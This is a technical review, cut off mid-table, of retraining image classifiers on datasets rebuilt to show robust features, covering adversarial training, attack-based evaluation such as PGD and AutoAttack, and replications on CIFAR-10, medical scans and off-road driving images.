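# Retraining Image Classifiers on Images That Show Robust Features: What It Improves and Where It Stops

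## What a robust feature is and how robustness is tested

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and picks one label for it from a fixed list, such as cat, frog or truck. Researchers train one by running labelled pictures through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels. This procedure doesn't restrict which patterns the network uses. It may pick up both the outline of a cat's ears and a faint speckle that is more common in the cat photographs but that no person would notice. Both patterns help on ordinary test pictures, but an attacker can change the speckle, and with it the classifier's label, without visibly changing the picture. A picture altered in this way is usually called an adversarial example.

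One proposed remedy is to find the robust features that a classifier uses and then train it further on images that show them clearly. This is attractive partly because it changes only the images and not the training method. Judging whether it works requires a definition of "robust" and a way to test the result, and testing has proved harder than defining the term.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

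### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The standard definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues' *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). A feature is any function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a number. How furry the picture looks is a feature, and so is the average greenness of its bottom row of pixels. To keep the mathematics short there are only two classes, with a label $y$ of +1 (cat, say) or −1 (anything else), and every feature has mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

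$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\;\ge\;\rho \qquad (\rho>0)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and labels drawn from the data distribution $D$. A feature is robustly useful if the same thing holds after the worst change that an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma \qquad (\gamma>0)$$

Here $\delta$ is a change added to the image, $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes, and the "inf" selects the most damaging change for each image. A non-robust feature is one that passes the first test but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge 0$.

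Suppose a feature averages 0.1 on cats and −0.1 on everything else, so that it is useful with $\rho=0.1$, and the permitted changes to the image can move its value by 0.2 either way. An attacker can lower the value on cats and raise it on everything else, which changes the average of $y\cdot f$ to 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. The feature now points to the wrong class on average, so a classifier would do better to ignore it. A feature with $\rho=0.9$ would still average 0.7 after the same attack. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the size of the permitted changes. If they could move the value by only 0.05, the weaker feature would be robust too.

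In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used a test devised by Ilyas and colleagues to look for useful fragile features in five medical image collections. They altered each training image very slightly so that an already trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabeled it as that class. To a radiologist, the scans would look normal and the labels would be nonsense. A new network trained on these images still reached 59% accuracy on the unaltered test images of PathMNIST, a set of tissue images on which guessing gives 11%. It can only have learned to do this from patterns that the small alterations added.

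Ilyas and colleagues point out that their formula would wrongly count a blend of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one as "useful and non-robust". They also accept that adversarial examples can have causes other than non-robust features. A more basic objection is that "useful" here means only useful to a network trained on labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of feature on networks that learn without labels. With contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of one image, CIFAR-10 images rebuilt to hold only robust features gave 79% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave, while images holding only non-robust features gave 43%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That may well be right, but when a network is trained on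 labels, the shortcuts still raise its accuracy and leave it open to attack.

### How much the attacker may change

Everything above depends on the set of permitted changes, which in practice researchers fix with a budget, written epsilon. A digital picture stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. An L-infinity budget caps the change to each of these numbers. With a budget of 8/255, the usual choice for CIFAR-10, every colour value may move up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change every value in the picture at once. Some papers give this budget as 0.031, which is practically the same amount on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual budget for ImageNet is 4/255.

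An L2 budget instead limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The common L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker could change one colour value by half its range, or change all 3,072 values in the picture by a little over 2 levels each.

An L2 budget of 0.5 is an easier test than an L-infinity budget of 8/255, so scores on it are higher. If every value in a CIFAR-10 picture changes by the full 8/255, the L2 length of the change is 8/255 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.7, more than three times the usual L2 budget. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled the published results for 186 models. Those tested at L-infinity 8/255 correctly classified an average of 53% of CIFAR-10 test images under attack, and those tested at L2 0.5 averaged 76%, though the two groups contain different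 models.

Budgets are also only a rough measure of whether an image still looks the same to a person. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that human volunteers misclassified many of the attacked images that its best model got wrong. A perfect score under attack is therefore not a sensible target, because some permitted changes alter the image enough to mislead people too.

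### Two training objectives

Standard training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(\theta,x,y)\,]$$

The loss $L$ is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. Its formula has no term that distinguishes ears from speckle, so training can teach the network to use either one if that lowers the loss.

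Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, puts an attacker inside the formula:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

$S$ is the set of changes within the budget. For each image, the inner "max" finds the change that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer "min" adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. The attacks depend on the current network, so they must be recomputed throughout training. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven attack steps for every training image on every pass, so each update of the network needed seven extra gradient computations. Their network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with standard training. Under their strongest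 attack, its accuracy was 45.8%.

Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than standard models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison at L-infinity 8/255 has 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, while the best standard model has 99.5% clean accuracy.

Retraining on chosen images changes the training data but keeps the standard objective. If the fragile patterns in the new images no longer predict the label, relying on them no longer helps minimise the ordinary loss. Ilyas and colleagues used this reasoning to build their robust-features dataset, whose images match the originals only in the features that an adversarially trained model uses.

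### Attacks as tests

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, testers would find the worst permitted change for each image, but this is rarely feasible for any but small networks, so they run the best attacks they have and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Other attacks might succeed on some of those images, so the reported figure is an upper bound on the true one, and weak attacks overstate the model's robustness.

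The workhorse is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an L-infinity budget, one step of it is:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every colour value, the direction that raises the loss. PGD repeatedly moves each value by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction, then uses the projection $\Pi$ to return any value outside the budget to its edge. Mądry and colleagues had reasonable evidence for relying on PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the final losses for each image were nearly the same. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would withstand any attack that uses only gradients.

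Gradient-based tests of robustness assume that the gradient can guide an attack to adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven appeared strong because their gradients were not a usable guide. Some of the defences passed the image through a step with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. These methods make adversarial examples harder to find but do not remove them. Using attacks designed to get around each method, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially.

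They also listed warning signs of a faulty test. One is that an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images, since an attacker who can change every pixel at will should always succeed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for paper ballots, reports a gradient attack with a budget of 255/255 that left a network with 16% accuracy. That budget allows any change to any pixel, so the attack could have turned every ballot into the same grey rectangle.

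A network can hide its gradients without anyone intending it, simply by being very confident. The usual loss, cross-entropy, has the gradient

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability computed from the scores. When the correct class has a probability of 1 to within rounding error, every term is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, and it does not alter a single decision that the network makes.

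*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks meant to catch such cases without hand-tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One keeps the cross-entropy loss. The other uses the gap between the correct class's score and a wrong one's, divided by another gap between scores so that multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

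The table gives some of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network and for later defences by Atzmon, Pang, Xiao and their respective co-authors. The budget is either 8/255 or 0.031, and the figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Defence | No attack | PGD variant with cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
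| Adversarial training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3 | 79.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5 | 89.5 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3 | 40.0 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

The figure for adversarial training barely changes between the second column and the last. The network from Pang and colleagues looks nearly invulnerable to the cross-entropy attack, but changing the attack's loss brought its robustness to zero. The most effective single attack on Xiao and colleagues' defence was the one that doesn't use gradients, which is another of the warning signs. AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the one in the original paper for 48 of 49 models, and for 13 of them the drop was larger than ten percentage points.

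Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, but passing it does not prove that a model is robust. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built the public leaderboard described in *RobustBench* around AutoAttack, but they also invite outsiders to submit attacks tailored to particular models, in case AutoAttack has overestimated the robustness of some.

### Three things called robustness

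So far, "robust" has meant robust to an attacker. The word has at least two other common meanings, and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) treats all three as separate problems.

Common corruptions are damage that nobody aimed at the classifier: noise, blur, fog, heavy compression. The standard test is ImageNet-C, which, as *BIRD* (2025) describes it, applies 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Changed backgrounds and settings are a different matter again, because the picture is perfectly clear and only the company the object keeps has altered. ObjectNet consists of household objects that workers photographed in their own homes, at odd angles and in odd places. Waterbirds pastes birds onto landscapes, and in 95% of its training pictures the waterbirds are over water and the landbirds over land. The background there is a spurious cue,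 a pattern that predicts the label in training without being part of the object, and a model that relies on it will go wrong on a duck in a field. (Shape bias, how often a model follows shape when shape and texture disagree, describes which cue a model prefers and is not itself a kind of robustness.)

A gain in one kind of robustness can come with no gain, or even a loss, in another. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed at a roughly constant fraction of ordinary accuracy, so the training gave no extra robustness on that test. On ObjectNet the fraction fell. In another test, they replaced the background of each picture with either one from the same class or a random one. With random backgrounds instead of same-class ones, a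 standard network lost 9.7% of its accuracy and one of the L2-trained networks lost 18.9%.

Their explanation is that an L2 budget limits the total change to an image. If a network uses only the object, the attacker can use the whole budget there, but if the network also uses the background, the attacker has to split the budget between the two. Adversarial training can therefore reward a network for relying on the background. An L-infinity budget limits the change to each colour value separately, so the attacker has nothing to split. The effect was weaker for L-infinity networks, five of ten having a larger background gap than the standard networks, compared with nine of the ten L2 networks. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) even find that, in a simplified mathematical model, L-infinity perturbations reduce reliance on a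 spurious cue when the cue is only moderately tied to the label or when the real feature is easy to learn.

A gain does sometimes carry over, as in the medical study, where adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images in four of the five collections. On OctMNIST's retinal scans, accuracy rose from 28% to 61% on corrupted scans but fell from 83% to 73% on clean ones. However, Mouton and colleagues did not train their standard networks on corrupted images, and they acknowledge that doing so might have narrowed the gap.

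## Training sets rebuilt to show only robust features

Researchers can't remove the fragile patterns from a training set by hand because no list of them exists. Ilyas and colleagues instead used an adversarially trained network and counted whatever features it uses as robust. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images around those features, then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way.

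### How the images are made

Ilyas and colleagues first trained a robust network. They used a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, and trained it adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5. Its final layer only computes a weighted sum for each class from the numbers in the layer before it, so those numbers are the features the network uses to choose a class. Together they form the image's representation, $g(x)$.

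For each training image $x$, they then picked a second image at random, whatever its class, and adjusted its pixels until its representation was close to that of $x$:

$$\min_{x_r}\;\lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2$$

This is gradient descent on the pixels. It works much like PGD, except that it shrinks a distance instead of raising a loss, and it doesn't limit how much the picture can change. On CIFAR-10 it took 1,000 steps of length 0.1, with every colour value kept between 0 and 1. Two CIFAR-10 pictures can be at most about 55 apart in L2 norm, so the steps were long enough in total to turn any picture into any other.

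The finished image takes the label of $x$, not that of the image it started as. Suppose $x$ is a cat and the randomly chosen starting image is a truck. The truck's pixels change until the robust network's representation of the image is nearly the same as its representation of the cat. The result, which also looks something like a cat to a person, goes into the new training set labeled as a cat.

It may seem perverse to begin with a truck. The reason lies in what Ilyas and colleagues wanted from the new set, which they wrote as a condition on every feature $f$:

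$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat D_R}[\,f(x)\cdot y\,]=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\,f(x)\cdot y\,] & \text{if the robust network uses } f\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $D$ is the original data and $\hat D_R$ the rebuilt data. Features that the robust network uses should predict the label exactly as well in $\hat D_R$ as in $D$, and all other features should not predict it at all. Matching the representations satisfies the first line. The second line is harder to satisfy because there is no way to list all the features that the robust network ignores, let alone adjust them one by one.

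The descent starts from a randomly chosen picture so that leftover non-robust features don't predict the label. If it started from the target cat picture itself, the distance would already be zero and the picture would come out unchanged, with its non-robust features intact. If it started from a different cat, that cat's leftover features would still go with the label "cat". With a random start, pictures labelled "cat" carry leftovers from trucks, frogs and ships in the same proportions as pictures labelled "frog" do, so the leftovers don't help a classifier tell cats from frogs. Ilyas and colleagues also tried starting from random noise, which leaves no traces of an earlier picture, and used 10,000 steps for that version.

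All this assumes that the descent changes only the features it targets, which nothing in the procedure guarantees. The pixel changes that give the truck a cat's ears might also add a little cat speckle, a fragile pattern that would then match the label again.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the percentage of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments. The last two rows are controls, for which they rebuilt the training images with a standard network instead of a robust one.

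| Training images | Training | No attack | Attack, L2 0.25 | Attack, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Rebuilt with a robust network, from images | Standard | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Rebuilt with a robust network, from noise | Standard | 84.10 | 48.27 | 29.40 |
| Rebuilt with a standard network, from images | Standard | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
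| Rebuilt with a standard network, from noise | Standard | 45.60 | 1.50 | 0.0 |

At the smaller budget, training on the rebuilt images raised accuracy under attack from about 4% to 48%, even though the new network was trained without adversarial examples. Images rebuilt with a standard network gave good clean accuracy but almost no robustness, so thoroughly altering the images is not enough to produce the gain. The control built from noise did badly even without an attack, possibly because its images were too unlike real ones. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when they trained other architectures on the rebuilt images, so the effect doesn't depend on copying one network's parameters through the images.

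Adversarial training does better in every column. Training on the image-built set gives a little over half of adversarial training's gain in robustness at the 0.25 budget and less than a third at 0.5. It also lowers clean accuracy more, by almost 10 points compared with about 4.

Part of the robustness that the new network lacks on ordinary images is present on rebuilt ones. At a budget of 0.25, the network correctly classified 77.33% of attacked images from its own rebuilt training set, 62.49% of attacked test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% of attacked ordinary test images. The last figure is the one for the noise-built set. The first drop, of about 15 points, is the usual gap between images a network has trained on and new ones of the same kind. The second, of about 14 points, comes from the difference between rebuilt images and photographs. Training on more rebuilt images might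 well reduce the first drop, but the second looks harder to reduce because a rebuilt image exactly like a photograph would contain the fragile patterns again.

Ilyas and colleagues checked their attacks by running PGD for up to 2,500 steps, trying a second loss function for 1,000 steps, and searching over step sizes. The accuracy never changed by more than two points. But both attacks follow gradients, and *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) reports that models trained on such a set are not robust under stronger tests.

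The robustness gained by training on rebuilt images is easy to reproduce at small perturbation budgets. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), a collection of comments and replications, reports that Preetum Nakkiran, who was sceptical at first, trained models on the published images and found that the models were noticeably robust. The newest replication, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), shows that this robustness falls quickly as the budget grows. It used L-infinity budgets and a 100-step PGD attack that pushes each image towards one chosen wrong class. At 3/255, the network trained on rebuilt images had 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for a standard network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At the usual 8/255, it had 2.0%, and the adversarially trained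 network had 61.6%.

Crawford and colleagues looked for the cause of the lost robustness. One possibility was that the network had learned only robust features but had weak spots of its own, unrelated to what predicts the label. To test this, they trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting parameters and measured how much each successful attack on the first network changed the outputs of the other four. An attack on a weak spot specific to the first network should hardly affect the others. At 8/255, fewer than one in ten successful attacks had so little effect.

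That left fragile features as the likely cause, so Crawford and colleagues repeated the rebuilding procedure, using the network trained on rebuilt images as the source. If that network had relied on robust features, the new images should have resembled their targets. Instead, they mostly resembled their starting images, as also happens when the source is a standard network. Judging images by eye gives fairly weak evidence, but it agrees with the attack measurements. The researchers conclude that what counts as a feature depends on both the image and how a network processes it, so standard training on a rebuilt set often can't make a network use robust features.

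Their explanation draws on *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), which used the same procedure to rebuild test images instead of training images. That paper argued that robust and fragile features are entangled, with robust features partly built out of fragile ones. If so, an image that clearly shows a robust feature also contains the fragile features that help make it up, and a network in standard training can learn those without learning the robust feature.

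### Sets in which only non-robust features match the label

Ilyas and colleagues also built two versions of the opposite kind of training set from CIFAR-10, using the relabelling method that Mouton and colleagues later applied to medical scans, with an L2 budget of 0.5. They chose each altered image's new class at random in the first version and used the next class on the list in the second, where every altered cat image was labelled "deer".

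Networks trained on these apparently mislabelled pictures correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test images in the random version and 43.7% in the fixed version. Guessing would get 10% right. The fixed version is the harsher test because whiskers and pointed ears predict "deer" in its training set, so a network that relied on them would get ordinary cats wrong.

Goh (2019) objected in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the random version isolates non-robust features less cleanly than it seems to. For example, a robust feature might be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the budget might let an attacker move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature's average agreement with the label is zero. But if the alteration moves the feature towards the new label in every image, the average agreement becomes 0.1. This is tiny, but the shift is consistent, so a network could learn from it.

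To measure the leak, Goh trained a new linear classifier on the random version's images and labels, using only ten simple features taken from a robust linear classifier. It classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which appears to be Ilyas and colleagues' figure for a nine-class subset of ImageNet. It is more than a third of their CIFAR-10 figure, 63.3%. Goh regards the estimate as a weak lower bound. The same method gave 6.81% on the fixed version, which is worse than guessing, so there was no sign of a leak.

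Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the point in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replying that possible leakage was one of their main reasons for making the fixed version. In the cat-and-dog example, if every cat gets the label "dog", the same nudge only lowers the feature from +1 to +0.9 on pictures whose new label corresponds to −1. The feature still strongly indicates the wrong label, so any accuracy on ordinary images must come from something other than this feature.

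They also pointed to a test in the original paper that shows which kind of feature the network relied on more. Ilyas and colleagues shifted the labels of the test images in the same way as those of the training images, so that calling a cat a "deer" counted as correct. The network scored 16.2% on the shifted labels and 43.7% on the true ones, so it had mostly used the fragile patterns, even though the visible ones also predicted its training labels. They then made the same kind of training set using an adversarially trained network to produce the alterations. A new network trained on that set scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, which suggests that a robust network's perturbations carry very little fragile information for a new network to learn.

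I think the reply succeeds for the fixed version, and that the random version should get less weight than it usually does. Replications mostly agree with both results. Goh and Nakkiran each reproduced the fixed version, and Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% for the random version and 33.4% for the fixed one.

This result can't be extended to all adversarial examples. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. When Crawford and colleagues built relabelled sets out of such examples, networks trained on them reached only 11.3% and 7.8% accuracy on ordinary images, so these perturbations contained nothing useful to learn. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues don't dispute that such attacks exist, since they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. Retraining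 a network on images with every fragile feature removed could therefore still leave it vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### Mixing rebuilt images with ordinary ones

Anyone retraining a classifier in practice would probably want to keep the ordinary photographs and add rebuilt images to them. Wang and Horne (2020) tested such mixtures in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, using the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images that Ilyas and colleagues had published. They filled a fixed share of every 128-image training batch with rebuilt images, and tested shares from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

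Accuracy under PGD rose with the share of rebuilt images, and the first 10% made a large difference. Training a ResNet-50 only on rebuilt images lowered its clean accuracy from 94.84% to 84.75%, but including 10% ordinary images in each batch limited the loss to about 4 points. The pattern was similar for two other networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, although the rebuilt images came from a ResNet-50.

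It is a little surprising that a small share helps so much, because fragile patterns still predict the label on all the ordinary images in the batch, and a network can still lower the standard loss by using them. A stronger test would be useful. Wang and Horne's L2 attacks ran for 100 steps, but their L-infinity attacks ran for only seven, and they tried no gradient-free attacks. Even against the seven-step attacks, the benefit did not hold up at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They describe the mixture as an effective defence but acknowledge that it is less robust than the best defences of the time.

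They also tested changes that alter pixel values more, such as rotating the picture, and here the network trained on rebuilt images was less robust than one trained on ordinary images. They tried 31 rotations of each test image, up to 30 degrees either way, and counted the image as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every rotation. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images passed on 36.77% of the test images, compared with 24.94% for the same design trained on rebuilt images. When they combined the rotations with shifts of up to three pixels, the figures were 15.28% and 9.88%.

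Some of this drop reflects lower clean accuracy. But if rotation had reduced both networks' accuracy by the same proportion, the one trained on rebuilt images would have scored about 33%, so those images seem to have made it somewhat more sensitive to rotation as well. Showing both networks rotated images during training raised the scores to 58.75% and 42.62% without closing the gap. Network designs made specially to cope with rotation did not close it either. The best of these scored 86.1% when trained on ordinary images and 70.86% when trained on rebuilt ones.

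Ilyas and colleagues used a source network trained only against small L2 changes, so the features it passes on are robust only in that sense. Wang and Horne considered making a second training set from a network that is robust to rotation. They decided that the procedure wouldn't work, because it would in effect give different labels to the same object in different poses.

They also could not reach the published accuracy on the sets in which only non-robust features match the label, even after a careful search over training settings. Several other people did reproduce that experiment, so the problem probably lay in the settings, but the result may be more fragile than it appears from the published numbers.

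### Off-road driving and medical images

Most of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny and show one object each. Deoli, Vierling and Kumar (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks*, tried the procedure on much messier images of forests and dirt tracks. Their networks had to label every pixel as one of ten classes, such as grass, sky or trail. The dataset had 1,442 images, 794 of them for training.

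Deoli and colleagues adversarially trained two network designs, U-Net and LinkNet, once against L2 attacks and once against L-infinity attacks, and used the four resulting networks to make four rebuilt training sets. They measured performance by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover. Both designs scored 0.69 on the validation images when trained on ordinary images. When trained on the rebuilt sets, they scored between 0.57 and 0.60, and the loss was several times higher. The researchers also report that the predicted regions looked worse than one would expect from the scores, with networks failing to separate the surfaces properly.

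They ran no attack on the networks trained on rebuilt images, so the study measures how much the procedure lowers performance on unattacked images but not whether it improves robustness. The drop may be larger than necessary, because they had fewer than 800 training images and used only 100 adjustment steps, where Ilyas and colleagues used 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on larger pictures. Adversarial training did help. The standard U-Net's score fell to 0.48 under an L2 attack, while the U-Net trained against that attack scored 0.71.

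Medical images give a better idea of how much useful information a rebuilt set would lose. Mouton and colleagues compared their relabelled sets with adversarial training on ordinary scans, though they didn't rebuild any scans with a robust network. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with two classes, a network trained only on non-robust features reached 82% on unaltered test images, where guessing gives 50%.

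Removing non-robust features lowered accuracy on unattacked images in some collections. On the tissue images of PathMNIST, adversarial training reduced it from 88.6% to 76.1%. Across the five collections, the adversarially trained networks scored between 57% and 74% under AutoAttack at 4/255, while all the other networks scored almost zero. These figures don't directly measure the effect of retraining on chosen images, but they make it unlikely that a hospital could switch to robust features without losing some accuracy on clean scans.

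### The need for a robust network

Only the sets rebuilt with an adversarially trained network made new networks noticeably more robust. This limits the method as a remedy, because making the images requires a network that is already more robust than the one trained on them. The quality of the source network also matters. *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* (2022) improved adversarial training by adding a second dataset, then rebuilt CIFAR-style training images twice, once with the improved network and once with the ordinary adversarially trained one. Models trained on the improved network's images were more accurate and more robust.

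Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, found little benefit in trying to save effort by making the images once and reusing them for many networks. Rebuilding CIFAR-10 took them about six hours on one graphics processor, in addition to the time for adversarial training. A ResNet-50 trained on the rebuilt images had 21.8% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, similar to the result in the original experiment. Its accuracy was 2.3% at a budget of 1.0, which was the budget used to train the source network.

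Their alternative was to leave the images alone and have the new network copy the robust network's representation directly:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\lambda\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}(S_\theta(x),y)+L_R\big(g_S(x),g_T(x)\big)\Big]$$

$S_\theta$ is the new network and $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ its usual cross-entropy loss. The second term, $L_R$, grows as the new network's representation $g_S$ moves away from the robust network's representation $g_T$. The weight $\lambda$ is very small, so $L_R$ dominates. The training images are ordinary ones without adversarial perturbations, so this takes little more computation than standard training.

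At an L2 budget of 1.0, a ResNet-50 trained to copy the features of a robust VGG11 had 47.2% accuracy under attack, close to the 48.5% of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained on images rebuilt with VGG11 had 1.1%. Both methods are meant to transfer the same representation, but copying probably works better because its loss term penalises the new network for using different features. Rebuilt images only make the right features available, and a network given standard training on them can still learn to use others.

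Ilyas and colleagues describe their experiment as a form of distillation, which usually means training one network to imitate another. They could have changed the loss, as Vaishnavi and colleagues later did, but they changed only the images because they wanted to know whether vulnerability comes partly from the data. In their reply to critics, Engstrom and colleagues call the rebuilt set a counterexample to any claim that a standard ingredient of training, such as a particular architecture or optimiser, makes a network vulnerable whatever the dataset. That seems right at small budgets. But the experiment shows only what images can do once adversarial training has found the robust features, and it offers no way to find those features without adversarial training.

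## What stronger attacks found in models trained on rebuilt sets

In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe looked for a way to make robust training images without first training a robust network. Networks trained on their images resisted PGD better than adversarially trained ones did, but their accuracy fell to almost zero under AutoAttack. So did the accuracy of networks trained on the robust-features dataset of Ilyas and colleagues. These results are the main reason to doubt the robustness figures for rebuilt images, although a later study found that part of the collapse came from how the networks were trained.

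### Optimising the training images directly

Adversarial training searches for the parameters that give the lowest loss under attack. Tsilivis and colleagues kept that goal but searched over training sets instead:

$$\min_{D_{\text{train}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f(x+\delta;\,D_{\text{train}}),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(\,\cdot\,;D_{\text{train}})$ is the model that comes out of fitting to the set $D_{\text{train}}$. For a neural network this is very hard to solve, because a change to one training pixel affects the model only through a whole training run. They therefore used kernel regression, whose predictions have an explicit formula:

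$$\hat f(x)=K(x,X_S)\,K(X_S,X_S)^{-1}\,Y_S$$

$X_S$ is the set of training images, $Y_S$ is their labels, and $K$ measures how similar two images are. The prediction for a new image is a sum of the training labels, weighted according to these similarities. Because the formula is explicit, calculus gives the effect of every training pixel on every prediction. The similarity measure was a neural tangent kernel, which makes kernel regression behave like training an infinitely wide neural network. The hope was that images optimised for the kernel would also suit real networks.

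The algorithm is called adv-KIP, after Kernel Inducing Points (KIP), an earlier method for shrinking training sets. On CIFAR-10 it starts from 40,000 ordinary training images. In each round it draws another 10,000 labelled images to stand in for the test set and perturbs them with PGD against the current kernel model. It then adjusts the pixels and labels of the 40,000 training images so that the model does better on the perturbed images. It stops when accuracy on attacked held-out images no longer rises. The final training images still look much like the originals.

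With a kernel corresponding to a three-layer fully connected network, this gave 60.1% clean accuracy and 36.3% accuracy under PGD at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Sets made with plain KIP, which doesn't use adversarial attacks when optimizing the images, gave almost no robustness.

Tsilivis and colleagues then trained ordinary convolutional networks in the standard way on the optimised images and, separately, on a robust-features dataset they built from an L-infinity-robust ResNet-50. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly, with a budget of 8/255 for both attacks. The small network has three convolutional layers and one linear layer.

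| Network | Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Standard, adv-KIP images | 72.10 | 67.03 | 0.00 |
| Small network | Standard, robust-features dataset | 59.15 | 52.91 | 0.00 |
| Small network | Adversarial | 58.07 | 31.49 | 26.18 |
| VGG11 | Standard, adv-KIP images | 74.88 | 53.18 | 0.27 |
| VGG11 | Standard, robust-features dataset | 61.59 | 34.64 | 0.40 |
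| VGG11 | Adversarial | 69.69 | 24.88 | 24.09 |
| ResNet20 | Standard, adv-KIP images | 81.53 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| ResNet20 | Standard, robust-features dataset | 66.29 | 7.35 | 0.00 |
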